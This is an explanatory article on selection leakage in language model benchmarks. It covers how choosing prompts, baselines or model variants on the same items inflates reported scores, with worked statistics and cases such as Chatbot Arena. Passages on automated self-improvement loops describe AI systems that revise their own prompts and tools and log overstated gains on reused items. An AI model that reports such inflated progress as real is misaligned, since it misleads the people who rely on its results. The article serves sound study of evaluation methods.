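# Selection leakage: tuning methods and baselines on the same validation set in language model benchmarks

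## What is selection leakage, and how does it differ from other flaws in a benchmark result?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 such benchmarks, divides each into a phenomenon (the ability people care about), a task that stands in for it, and a metric. For GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with a stored answer.

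An item is one word problem with its stored answer, or label. Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, so on a set of 200 items each one counts for half a percentage point. The 200 problems are a sample from a much larger pool of problems that could have been written, and the score is useful as an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score.

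Machine learning researchers usually divide their labelled items into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on those items. They use the validation set, also called the development or dev set, to choose among candidates, the configurations they might end up using. They use the test set only to score what they have already chosen. The candidate that scores best on the validation set may do so partly because it happens to suit those particular items, so researchers need a separate set to evaluate it.

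Researchers often use language models without training them. They write a prompt, the text that goes before or around each item, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, adapt the three-way division to this case. They advise social scientists to use 10–20% of their labelled texts for exploring (reading the model's errors and rewriting the prompt freely), 40–60% for comparing a fixed list of prompts, and 20–30% for scoring the best one. The exploring portion serves roughly as a training set, except that the researcher learns from it instead of the model.

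### An ordinary study, start to finish

Suppose a team is developing a prompting method in which the model restates each word problem in its own words before solving it. The team uses 200 labelled problems as a validation set. It writes a prompt, runs the model on all 200 problems and computes the accuracy. Then it reads the wrong answers, notices that the model often makes errors with units, adds a line about units to the prompt and runs all 200 problems again. After ten versions, it keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

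The team also needs a baseline, an existing or simpler method to compare against, so it tries three wordings of a plain instruction to think step by step on the same 200 problems and keeps the best one. The paper's main table has one row for each winner, showing its accuracy on those 200 problems. The gain reported in the abstract is the difference between the two accuracies.

Information from the 200 items entered that table at several points:

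1. When the team read the wrong answers and added the line about units, it shaped the next version to suit these problems. Some of that will help on any word problem and some of it won't.
2. When the team picked the best of ten versions, it picked the one that did best on these problems, whether through merit or luck.
3. The baseline went through the same filter, with three chances instead of ten.
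4. The team then printed the scores that had decided both choices.

The team used the validation set properly until it reported the winners' scores on that same set. A winner's accuracy on the items used to select it is its selection score. Its accuracy on items that played no part in the choice is its held-out score, and the inflation is the selection score minus the held-out score. If the team had run its two winners on fresh problems and reported those results, both estimates would have been sound, but the baseline would still have had fewer tuning attempts.

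### What the term covers

Selection leakage occurs when information from scored items enters a result through choices among candidates, without any training on those items. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, uses the same term for letting holdout scores guide the choice of a model, its settings or its random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). Roth compared several kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that, at ordinary dataset sizes, selection leakage did far more damage than computing scaling constants on all the data before splitting it, the mistake that textbooks stress most. Roth leaves open whether that ranking holds for text.

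Information about the validation problems leaks into the team's choice of prompt, even though the model's weights never change. Suppose all ten of the team's prompts would score the same on the whole pool of word problems. Their scores on any particular 200 problems will still differ a little, because each prompt works better on some problems than on others. The team picks the prompt with the top score, which is the one that had the best luck with this sample. The best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the winner's true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Fang and colleagues point out that the phenomenon "does not depend on model training" and occurs wherever people compare alternatives on one labelled dataset, including in questionnaire design.

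In classical machine learning, researchers often use nested cross-validation, which retrains the model on different portions of the data so that tuning and scoring never share items. This remedy doesn't transfer to a fixed prompt on a frozen model, because there is nothing to retrain and the model gives the same answers however the data is split (so long as its output involves no randomness). The researcher only needs to score the prompt on items that weren't used to choose it.

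Their worked example shows how hard it is to interpret a score measured on the development items. A model graded how specific students' study goals were, and Krippendorff's alpha measured its agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give. The first prompt scored 0.222 on ten conversations. The disagreements showed that the model graded too generously and was also counting whether a goal was measurable, and rewriting the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.894. Much of that improvement is surely real, since the first prompt had left the concept vague, but agreement on the conversations that guided the rewriting can't show how much of it is.

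The team could have done all of this in good faith. Each of their steps was sensible, and conscientious researchers do try one more version. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways in which a reported result can mislead and marks those that could plausibly happen by accident. These include picking the best prompt strategy after seeing the results and tuning further after looking at the test score.

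Sometimes the choice is automated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that rewrite parts of themselves, test each change on a limited number of tasks, and adopt it if it scores higher than the old version. These systems select changes using the same score that they log as progress.

### What gets selected

Researchers select prompts and the worked examples, called demonstrations, that many prompts contain. They also select decoding settings, which control how the model turns its probabilities into text. Temperature, for instance, sets how much chance enters the choice of each word. Anyone who trains a model also selects hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They usually keep the checkpoint with the best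 validation score.

With agents, which are models that act over many steps, the candidate may be a whole harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Hu and Tang mention prompt optimizers that rewrite instructions, agents that revise their own memories and tools, and searches that rewrite entire programs. The candidate can also be the model itself, as when a company tries five models on its own documents and buys the best one. All of these follow the same procedure the team used with its ten prompts.

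Researchers can also select among versions of the scoring code. According to Leech and colleagues, Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, under one evaluation package than under two others, because of very small differences in how the packages formatted the prompt. A researcher who runs several packages and reports the most favorable score has selected among them, even if unintentionally.

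### Contamination

A result is contaminated when the model had access to the answers, most simply because it trained on the benchmark's items. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced an extreme case by further training phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the training and test sets of several benchmarks. Its MMLU score rose from 42.9 to 75.1, well above the 64.5 of a model fifty times its size.

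Contamination is harder to avoid in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a set of 500 real software bugs. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give a more general definition, in which information correlated with the answer reaches the system by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to reflect. They distinguish five routes. Four run through training, and in the fifth the system gets the answers during the evaluation, for example by finding them on the web. A researcher's choice among candidates is not one of the five. The model's selection score in the 200-item study would be too high even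 if the model has never seen any of those word problems.

The remedies also differ. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not correct the team's table. Using new problems would correct it, but if they came from the same public website as the old ones, the model might have trained on them too.

The literature uses "leakage" and "contamination" inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues use "benchmark leakage" to mean contamination. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats leakage as the broad term and contamination as the special case where evaluation data appear in training data. Leech and colleagues define contamination as any influence of the test set on development. They therefore count tuning hyperparameters on test items as contamination but picking the best prompt afterwards as cherrypicking, though both are the same statistical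 mistake. The narrow sense of contamination, in which answers reach the model, is more useful because it separates problems that need different fixes.

### An under-tuned baseline

Tuning is the whole process of proposing candidates, scoring them and selecting one. A baseline is under-tuned when it receives less tuning than the method it is compared with, or less than it needs to reach the performance it is capable of. For example, a team might try ten versions of its own method but only three of the baseline.

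The clearest recent example comes from optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Many papers have claimed that their alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, train up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-examined the AdamW recipe that several of those papers had used as their baseline. Adjusting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

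Baselines can also get less compute when answering questions. Leech and colleagues cite the launch of Gemini, where Google compared Gemini's GSM8K score from a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score from ordinary step-by-step prompting.

Unequal tuning effort and selection leakage often occur together, as they do in the 200-item study, but either can occur alone. If the team scored its two winning prompts on fresh problems, selection would no longer inflate the scores, but the table would still compare a prompt picked after ten tries with one picked after three. If the team gave the baseline ten tries too but still reported the scores it used for selection, the effort would be equal, but both scores would probably be too high. Whether those two errors cancel in the difference between the scores is a separate question, as is what a fair comparison has to equalise.

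### A test that doesn't match the use

A score can be free of all these faults and still mislead because the benchmark uses the wrong items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to how it would handle the same mathematics with large, awkward numbers. Adding more AIME questions, even ones carefully kept out of tuning, would not help, because fresh items correct for selection only within the pool they come from.

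### When the split has the wrong name, or there is only one

For selection leakage, whether anybody used a split's items to choose something matters more than the split's name. The names are unreliable, so a reader cannot rule out leakage just by checking that the reported number comes from the test set. According to *Your first task*, part of the documentation for the common evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness, the tool scores on the test split if there is one and on the validation split otherwise. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a study of how models react to rephrased prompts, reports results on the official validation sets in a column headed "Test", because the test labels for most of its tasks are not public. This was reasonable because the researchers had taken their own validation items from the training data.

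Many public benchmarks offer no such choice of splits. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, has only one split, named "test". *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) had to create its own splits for HumanEval, the science questions of GPQA and the mixed reasoning tasks of BBH. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and found that most lacked a suitable held-out set, including seven that had none and no indication that one was planned.

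Selection leakage is easy to fix when a dataset has training examples to spare. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of language models on Arabic, used many datasets that had no development set, so it chose prompts and hyperparameters on 300 examples drawn at random from the training data. HumanEval has no training data, so a team that wants to tune a prompt and report a held-out score has to divide the 164 problems between the two, which leaves 82 for each if the split is even.

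## How far does picking the best of several candidates inflate its score?

Suppose the team with the 200 word problems reports the best score among four prompts, each of which would score 60% on the whole pool. The inflation is then entirely due to luck, and its average size is easy to calculate.

On a single problem a prompt scores 1 with probability p = 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A result of that kind has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here, and averaging over n problems divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score on n problems and the accuracy on the whole pool, is the square root:

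standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.24/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

With 200 problems the errors closely follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Each score is therefore 60% plus 3.5 points times a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By keeping the largest of the four scores, the team also keeps the largest of the four draws. A single draw averages zero, but the largest of four is negative only when all four are, which happens one time in 16, and it averages about 1.03. The largest of sixteen averages about 1.77. Hu and Tang call this average κ (kappa). For equally good candidates with independent errors,

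inflation = standard error × κ

That comes to about 3.6 points for four candidates and 6.1 points for sixteen. On average, the team would report 63.6% or 66.1% for a prompt whose true accuracy is 60%.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the selection. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their table of the expected gap for equally good options, which is 0.56 standard errors for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

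The name seems to come from their paper, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modeling blog. The post's author co-wrote an overlapping paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after theirs and, by the author's count, was cited three times in twenty years.

The bias is never negative on average, even if the errors aren't normally distributed. The top-scoring prompt has a score at least as high as the truly best prompt's, and a true accuracy no higher. Its score therefore exceeds its true accuracy by at least as much as the best prompt's score exceeds its own. The best prompt's difference averages zero, because the measured scores don't affect which prompt is truly best. The argument works for any number of candidates, even if their errors are related.

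### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The errors are usually related, because we score every prompt on the same 200 problems. If the sample contains unusually many hard problems, every score drops. We can split each prompt's error into a shared part and a part specific to that prompt. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages to zero over different samples of problems. Only the specific part contributes to the inflation.

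Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 3 points. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is 1.5 points too high on average. If the errors are always identical, choosing between them adds no bias.

If 30% of the error variance in the word-problem study is specific to each prompt, the prompt-specific standard error is √0.3 × 3.5, or about 1.9 points. The expected inflation then falls to about 2.0 points for four candidates and 3.4 for sixteen. Removing 70% of the variance reduces the inflation by only about 45%, because the inflation is proportional to the standard deviation.

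A team can estimate the specific part from its own logs. Hu and Tang take the difference between two candidates' results on each item, compute the variance of that difference across items, halve it and divide by n. For two equally accurate prompts, the variance is just the share of problems that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Two independent prompts at 60% would disagree in this way on 48% of problems, or 96 of the 200. The 30% case corresponds to disagreement on about 29 of them, which is more realistic for rewrites of a single prompt. (In Hu and Tang's own runs, the variance of the difference between a rewrite and the instruction it might replace was 0.03 to 0.2 per item, so they disagreed on very roughly 3% to 20% of items.)

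### Candidates that really differ

So far, all the prompts have been equally good, so the choice among them hasn't mattered. Teams tune because they expect some candidates to be better than others, and real differences in quality reduce the bias.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, for three options with evenly spaced true values. It is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbours are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for gaps of one and two because of a simulation error, which made the decline look much faster. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the incorrect figures.

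For three prompts spaced 3.5 points apart, the corrected figure implies an inflation of about 1.9 points. Most of the bias remains even though the team would pick the truly best prompt 73% of the time. This is because the best prompt is more likely to win on samples that favour it, and its score on those samples is too high.

Hu and Tang's Proposition 1 covers any number of candidates. It assumes that the candidates' true accuracies follow a normal distribution and that their errors do too:

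inflation = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

- σ (sigma) is the spread of the measured scores, meaning their standard deviation across candidates. It leaves out the shared error, which moves all the scores together.
- h² is the share of the variance of those scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If the true accuracies have standard deviation s and the specific errors have standard deviation e, then σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/(s² + e²).
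- κ is still the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.

The formula is based on regression to the mean. On average, the winner's measured score is σ × κ above the average candidate's. If half the variance among the scores is real, the best guess is that half of any candidate's measured lead is real, including the winner's. The other half is luck and won't reappear on fresh problems. Strictly, the proposition describes the measured gain over the prompt the candidate would replace, and it has an extra term for the average shared error. This term is zero if the team hasn't used the same items for an earlier choice.

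A wider spread in the prompts' true accuracies reduces the inflation, because it lowers 1 − h² proportionally more than it raises σ. Substituting the definitions gives (1 − h²) × σ = e²/√(s² + e²), which falls as s grows. When the true accuracies are far apart, a mediocre prompt is unlikely to be lucky enough to beat a good one. The table applies the formula to the word problems, and its last two rows assume that the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

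| The candidates | Inflation, K = 4 | Inflation, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Equally good, 30% of error variance specific | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Really different, independent errors | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Really different, 30% of error variance specific | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Inflation is greatest when all the candidates are equally good, because the luckiest candidate then always wins, and no winner can be luckier than that. Similarly, De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that unequal true accuracies can only reduce the expected amount by which the top score exceeds the best candidate's true accuracy.

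Selection also finds a better prompt. The winner's true accuracy exceeds the average candidate's by h² × σ × κ, which in the table's third row is 2.5 points for four candidates and 4.3 for sixteen. The inflation in that row is the same size, so the winner's measured lead over the average prompt is twice its true lead. Animal breeders have long used the same calculation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the superiority of selected parents will pass to their offspring. The symbol h² comes from that equation, where it stands for heritability.

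The real spread among the rewrites that Hu and Tang scored on held-out items ranged from 0.6 to 9.5 points, depending on the model and task. With a specific error of 1.9 points, between 9% and 96% of the variance would be real. The normal assumption can also mislead. One very bad rewrite widens the real spread but has no chance of winning, so h² comes out too high for the candidates that are competing. Hu and Tang found that the normal version of the formula overstated the reliability of the scores when a few extreme candidates were present.

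### More items, more candidates

For equally good candidates, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many labeled items. De la Pena and colleagues show that this rate holds however the candidates are correlated, exactly for normal errors and approximately for other errors when there are many items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive the same rate for the top entry on a public leaderboard. A team that tunes on half of HumanEval (82 problems) and compares sixteen independent candidates, each with a true accuracy of 60%, should expect an inflation of about 9.6 points.

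Additional problems reduce inflation more when the candidates really differ. In the third row of the table, increasing the number of problems from 200 to 800 would cut the sixteen-candidate inflation from 4.3 points to 1.4, a drop of about two thirds. The extra problems reduce the error in each score and make it less likely that a candidate wins because of error.

The inflation rises with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly:

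| Candidates (K) | κ | √(2 ln K) | Inflation at n = 200, equal candidates, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.7 |

Most of the inflation comes early. Going from one candidate to four adds 3.6 points, while going from sixteen to a hundred adds another 2.6, so even a team that tried only a handful of prompts can report an inflated score. K includes every candidate that the team would have kept had it scored highest, not just the prompts described in the paper.

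The third column is a popular shortcut for κ, where ln is the natural logarithm. It grows at the right rate for very large K, but it is always too high, and far too high for small K. With four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, so anyone using it to correct a reported score would subtract 5.8 points instead of the expected inflation of 3.6. Most prompt studies compare few enough candidates that they should look up κ or simulate it in a few lines of code.

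### Keeping only what beats the current version

Like the self-improving systems described earlier, many teams replace their current version, the incumbent, only if a new candidate scores higher. This rule stops some bad changes, but it also adds bias to the measured gains of the changes it accepts.

Hu and Tang give an example with only one candidate, so there is no best-of-K effect. The candidate's true accuracy is one standard error of the measured difference below the incumbent's. The measured difference is correct on average over all samples. But the team adopts the candidate only on samples where it appears to win, and on those samples the measurement is too favourable by about 1.53 standard errors on average.

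If two prompts give different results on 29 of the 200 word problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.7 points. A rewritten prompt that is truly 2.7 points worse than the current one will still score higher about 16% of the time, and when it does, the team will record an average gain of 1.4 points.

The effect is strongest when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful proposal can be accepted only by luck. In Hu and Tang's model, the average overstatement for first-round choices on 16 items is 6.0 points without the acceptance condition and 9.0 points with it. These calculations assume that no earlier choice used the same items. If a team chose its incumbent on those items, the incumbent's score is probably inflated too, which makes it harder to beat.

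### When the search makes the winner worse

In the formula, adding equally promising candidates inflates the winner's score more but never lowers its expected quality. In a real search, more tuning can lower it. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* for kernel ridge regression, a classical method for sorting examples into two classes. They generated 1,000 artificial training sets of 64 examples each and used an optimizer to adjust the method's settings step by step to minimize the cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise as the settings started to fit chance features of the particular sample.

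The same thing happened on real data. A simple version of the method used one scale setting for all the input features, and a flexible version used a separate setting for each. The flexible version can imitate the simple one by making all its settings equal, so its best possible performance is at least as good. But on a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, tuning the extra settings improved the selection criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) while the error on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. Across thirteen datasets, the simple version was significantly better on most and the flexible version on only one, but choosing by selection score would usually have picked the flexible one.

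Cawley and Talbot blame the variance of the selection criterion, which they think researchers neglect because they worry too much about its bias. A validation measure that scored every prompt 3 points too high would still pick the right prompt, but one that is correct on average and varies widely between samples often won't. When they increased the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the true optimum. More validation items therefore improve the choice as well as the accuracy of the score.

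They also tested a shortcut used in published studies, in which researchers tune once on all their data and then run cross-validation with the settings fixed. On all thirteen datasets, this gave a lower error than repeating the tuning inside each fold, even though there were only two settings to tune. The difference was 1.2 percentage points on a breast cancer dataset. Three learning algorithms, each tuned properly, were within about 0.2 points of one another on that dataset, so the choice of protocol affected the measured error there more than the choice of algorithm did.

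Another popular shortcut was to tune on the first five of a hundred data splits and use the median settings for all of them. When Cawley and Talbot scored kernel ridge regression this way and two other algorithms the strict way, kernel ridge regression came out significantly better. The three had been indistinguishable when all were scored the strict way. Reused test data explained only part of this, because the median of five searches is also a steadier choice than any one of them. Even when every algorithm used the shortcut, the comparison was still biased towards kernel ridge regression over one of the others, by a significant margin on five of the thirteen datasets.

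## Does the bias cancel when both methods are tuned on the same validation set?

It cancels only if both winners are inflated by the same amount. A winner's selection score is, on average, its true accuracy plus its inflation. If we subtract the baseline's score from the proposed method's, we get, on average,

reported gain = true gain + inflation of the proposed method − inflation of the baseline

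Hu and Tang call the net effect of the last two terms the overstatement of the gain. It can be negative, in which case the study makes the new method look worse than it is.

The team with the 200 word problems tuned both of its prompts on the same items. Some quirks of those items affect both prompts' scores alike, and this shared error drops out of the difference. If two fixed prompts were each scored on a separate set of 200 problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. Sharing the problems reduces this to about 2.7 points if 30% of the error variance is specific to each prompt, which is a good reason to share them.

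However, the inflation comes from the errors specific to each prompt, not from the shared error, and those specific errors remain when both sides use the same problems. A matching search on both sides makes the two inflations equal. Two methods tuned in exactly matching ways on separate validation sets of the same size would also have equal inflations, and the difference between their scores would be right on average, though noisier.

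According to the formula for the best of K candidates, the bias cancels if the method and the baseline have the same number of candidates, the same size of candidate-specific errors and the same real spread in quality. If any of these differ, the bias cancels only if the differences happen to offset one another.

### Three comparisons on the same 200 problems

Suppose the team tries 16 versions of its restating prompt and four of the plain instruction, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 60%, so restating the problem doesn't improve accuracy. With a prompt-specific error of 1.9 points, the highest-scoring restating prompt will score about 3.4 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring plain one about 2.0 points too high. The team should therefore expect to report a gain of about 1.4 points.

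Twenty equally good prompts each have the same chance of scoring highest. Sixteen of them belong to the proposed method, so it will show a gain over the baseline 80% of the time, ignoring ties. With ten tries against three, as in the team's original study, the false gain would be about 1.3 points, and the proposed method would win 77% of the time.

If the team instead copies a standard prompt from an earlier paper and runs it once, the baseline's score is not inflated on average, because nobody chose that prompt for its score on these problems. The gap between the two methods then includes all 3.4 points of the proposed method's inflation. Even if none of the 16 variations has any real effect, the best of them will beat this baseline 16 times out of 17.

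Trying the same number of prompts for each method doesn't guarantee that the bias cancels either. Suppose the team tries 16 for each. The plain instructions are minor rewordings with the same true accuracy, while the restating prompts vary in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best plain instruction's validation score is inflated by about 3.4 points, but the best restating prompt's score is inflated by only about 1.8, because that prompt was selected partly for its higher true accuracy. The comparison is therefore biased against the restating method by about 1.6 points.

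If the average restating prompt is as good as the plain ones, the one chosen from 16 is truly about 4.5 points better, but the team would report a gain of only 2.9 points. If instead the plain instructions varied and the restating prompts were all alike, the same bias would favour the restating method.

Cawley and Talbot found this problem with classical algorithms, where giving them all the same flawed tuning shortcut still favoured one of them. A difference in accuracy can also create a smaller mismatch, because scores vary less near 100%. If the method and the baseline each have 16 equally good candidates, and 30% of the error variance is specific to each candidate, a method at 90% would be inflated by about 2.1 points and a baseline at 80% by about 2.7. The true gain of 10 points would appear as about 9.3.

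### The search that doesn't appear in the paper

Papers often undercount the candidates tried for the proposed method. Before the team wrote its 16 restating prompts, it may have tried asking the model to draw a diagram or to list the known quantities first, and dropped both ideas because the score on the 200 problems fell. In that case, restating the problem was itself a candidate selected on those problems. The designers of the baseline probably discarded many ideas too, but if they worked on other problems, their choices can't have been fitted to these 200.

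Suppose the abandoned versions bring the team's total to 100, against 16 for the baseline. If all the versions were equally good and their specific errors were independent, the proposed method's inflation would be about 4.8 points instead of 3.4. The paper would report a comparison of 16 prompts against 16, but it would still show a false gain of about 1.4 points. This estimate is rough, because a real search moves from one version to a similar one and doesn't draw 100 independent candidates.

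Leech and colleagues say that researchers have to optimise their own method and the baselines by "a similar amount", but admit that this is hard to do. One reason is the hidden search, since few teams could say how many ideas they tried before settling on their method, and fewer still could put the baseline through an equivalent search.

The search can also extend across papers. Leech and colleagues use "meta-contamination" to mean reusing designs or hyperparameters that earlier researchers chose using the same test set. A team that builds a method from components that did well on GSM8K benefits from all the choices other teams made on those items, even if it runs only one candidate itself.

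### When the baseline has been over-selected

An earlier search on the same validation set can also inflate a baseline's score. Suppose another team picked the baseline as the best of 16 prompts on these same 200 problems, and our team now tests one new prompt, written in advance. If the two prompts are equally good, the new one will look about 3.4 points worse on average and will win only 1 time in 17. A new prompt that is truly 2 points better will look about 1.4 points worse on average, and the team might well abandon it.

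The top entry on a leaderboard is a baseline of this kind if many teams have competed on the same items, and so is the incumbent in an automated search, because it won an earlier round. Hu and Tang tested such incumbents with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and reused the same items in every round. With 16 items, changes accepted against a previously selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items implied 9.7. With 256 items, the figures were 0.5 and 1.1. The incumbent's own inflated score would explain why the overstatement was about half what the model implied, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

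These smaller overstatements still accumulate. Each accepted change overstates its gain by the amount it adds to the incumbent's inflation, so over a whole run the overstatements sum to the final version's inflation minus the starting version's. A researcher who compares the final instruction with the untouched starting one is again comparing a heavily selected candidate with a fixed baseline.

### What fresh problems fix and what equal tuning fixes

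Most of the examples so far have used equally good candidates, for which extra tuning is useless. When candidates differ in true accuracy, the side with more tries also finds a better prompt. Suppose the restating prompts and the plain ones have the same average accuracy, and the true accuracies on each side have a standard deviation of 3 points. With equal tuning, neither method is better. The table gives the average result for each way of running the study.

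| | 16 tries against 4 | 16 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Report the selection scores | A gain of 2.6 points, of which 1.9 come from the extra tuning and 0.7 from unequal inflation | No gain, but both scores are 1.8 points too high. A bias would remain if one side's candidates were more alike |
| Rescore both winners on fresh problems | A gain of 1.9 points, because the baseline is still under-tuned | No gain, and both scores are correct on average |

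Whether the 1.9 points matter depends on the question. A company that wants the better of these two particular prompts should take the restating one, and it needs only fresh problems to measure the difference properly. But a paper that recommends restating as a method would credit the method with the benefit of 12 extra tries, and more test data would only make the estimate of that misleading difference more precise. It is harder to say what researchers should equalise in practice, since tries can differ greatly in the resources they use and in how much the researcher learns from them.

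Both faults appear in research on harness evolution, in which an automated search repeatedly revises an agent's harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies did not compare the approach with simple baselines on an equal budget, and that they reported performance on the same benchmarks that guided the search.

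To check the effect of the budget, Wang and colleagues gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three models. All the methods could use the automatic tests that decide whether a task is solved. Harness evolution solved an average of 79.0% of the tasks in at least one of its five rounds. Running the original harness five times and keeping any attempt that passed did about as well, solving 82.0%.

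They then separated the tasks, using 45 to evolve the harness, 10 to choose a version and 34 to score it. The evolved harness and the original both solved 63.2% of the held-out tasks on average. Each of those 34 tasks counts for almost 3 points, so this experiment could easily miss a small improvement. A gain can remain even when budgets are equal. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to discover the rules by playing, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during each game raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions.

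### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, became the best-known case of unequal selection. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into an Arena Score with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from match results. A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means about 51%.

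Developers can test their models on the site before releasing them. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, published rules for this in March. An unreleased model competes under an anonymous label until its rating stabilises or its developer withdraws it, and the developer receives the result privately. A developer can therefore enter several variants of a model as candidates, use the votes as validation items, and release the variant that scores best.

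Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much developers used this option. They collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the competing models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. Their counts are approximate, because they relied on the models' own answers. (Many of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

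#### How much private testing could add

The size of the advantage is disputed, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different estimates. Its summary of findings reports that testing 10 variants raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, but the main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version, because *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site's operators, criticises a simulation with a gain of 100 points from 20 variants.

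Both estimates depend mainly on how much the simulated variants differ. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the size of these differences arbitrarily. In their technical note, they added that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise. They also see helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's job.

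The formula for inflation lets us separate real differences between variants from inflation caused by selection. Singh and colleagues calculate that an Arena Score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above the average one, the variants' measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than sampling noise can produce. About 47 points of the selected variant's lead would then be real, and only about 3 would be inflation.

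The operators are therefore right that most of the simulated gain is real. It could still mislead anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of developers' training methods. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with a weaker family of models overtook one with a stronger family by testing several variants while the rival submitted one. More votes wouldn't correct this, because the rival may have had a better variant that it never got to try.

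If all the variants are identical, the whole gain is inflation. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 points using the approximation √(2 ln K), but the exact value of κ gives 14.3. LMArena got about 11 from its own simulation, so the two sides disagree fairly little when they consider the same quantity. For 27 equally good variants, the exact formula gives about 13 points.

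#### The live experiments

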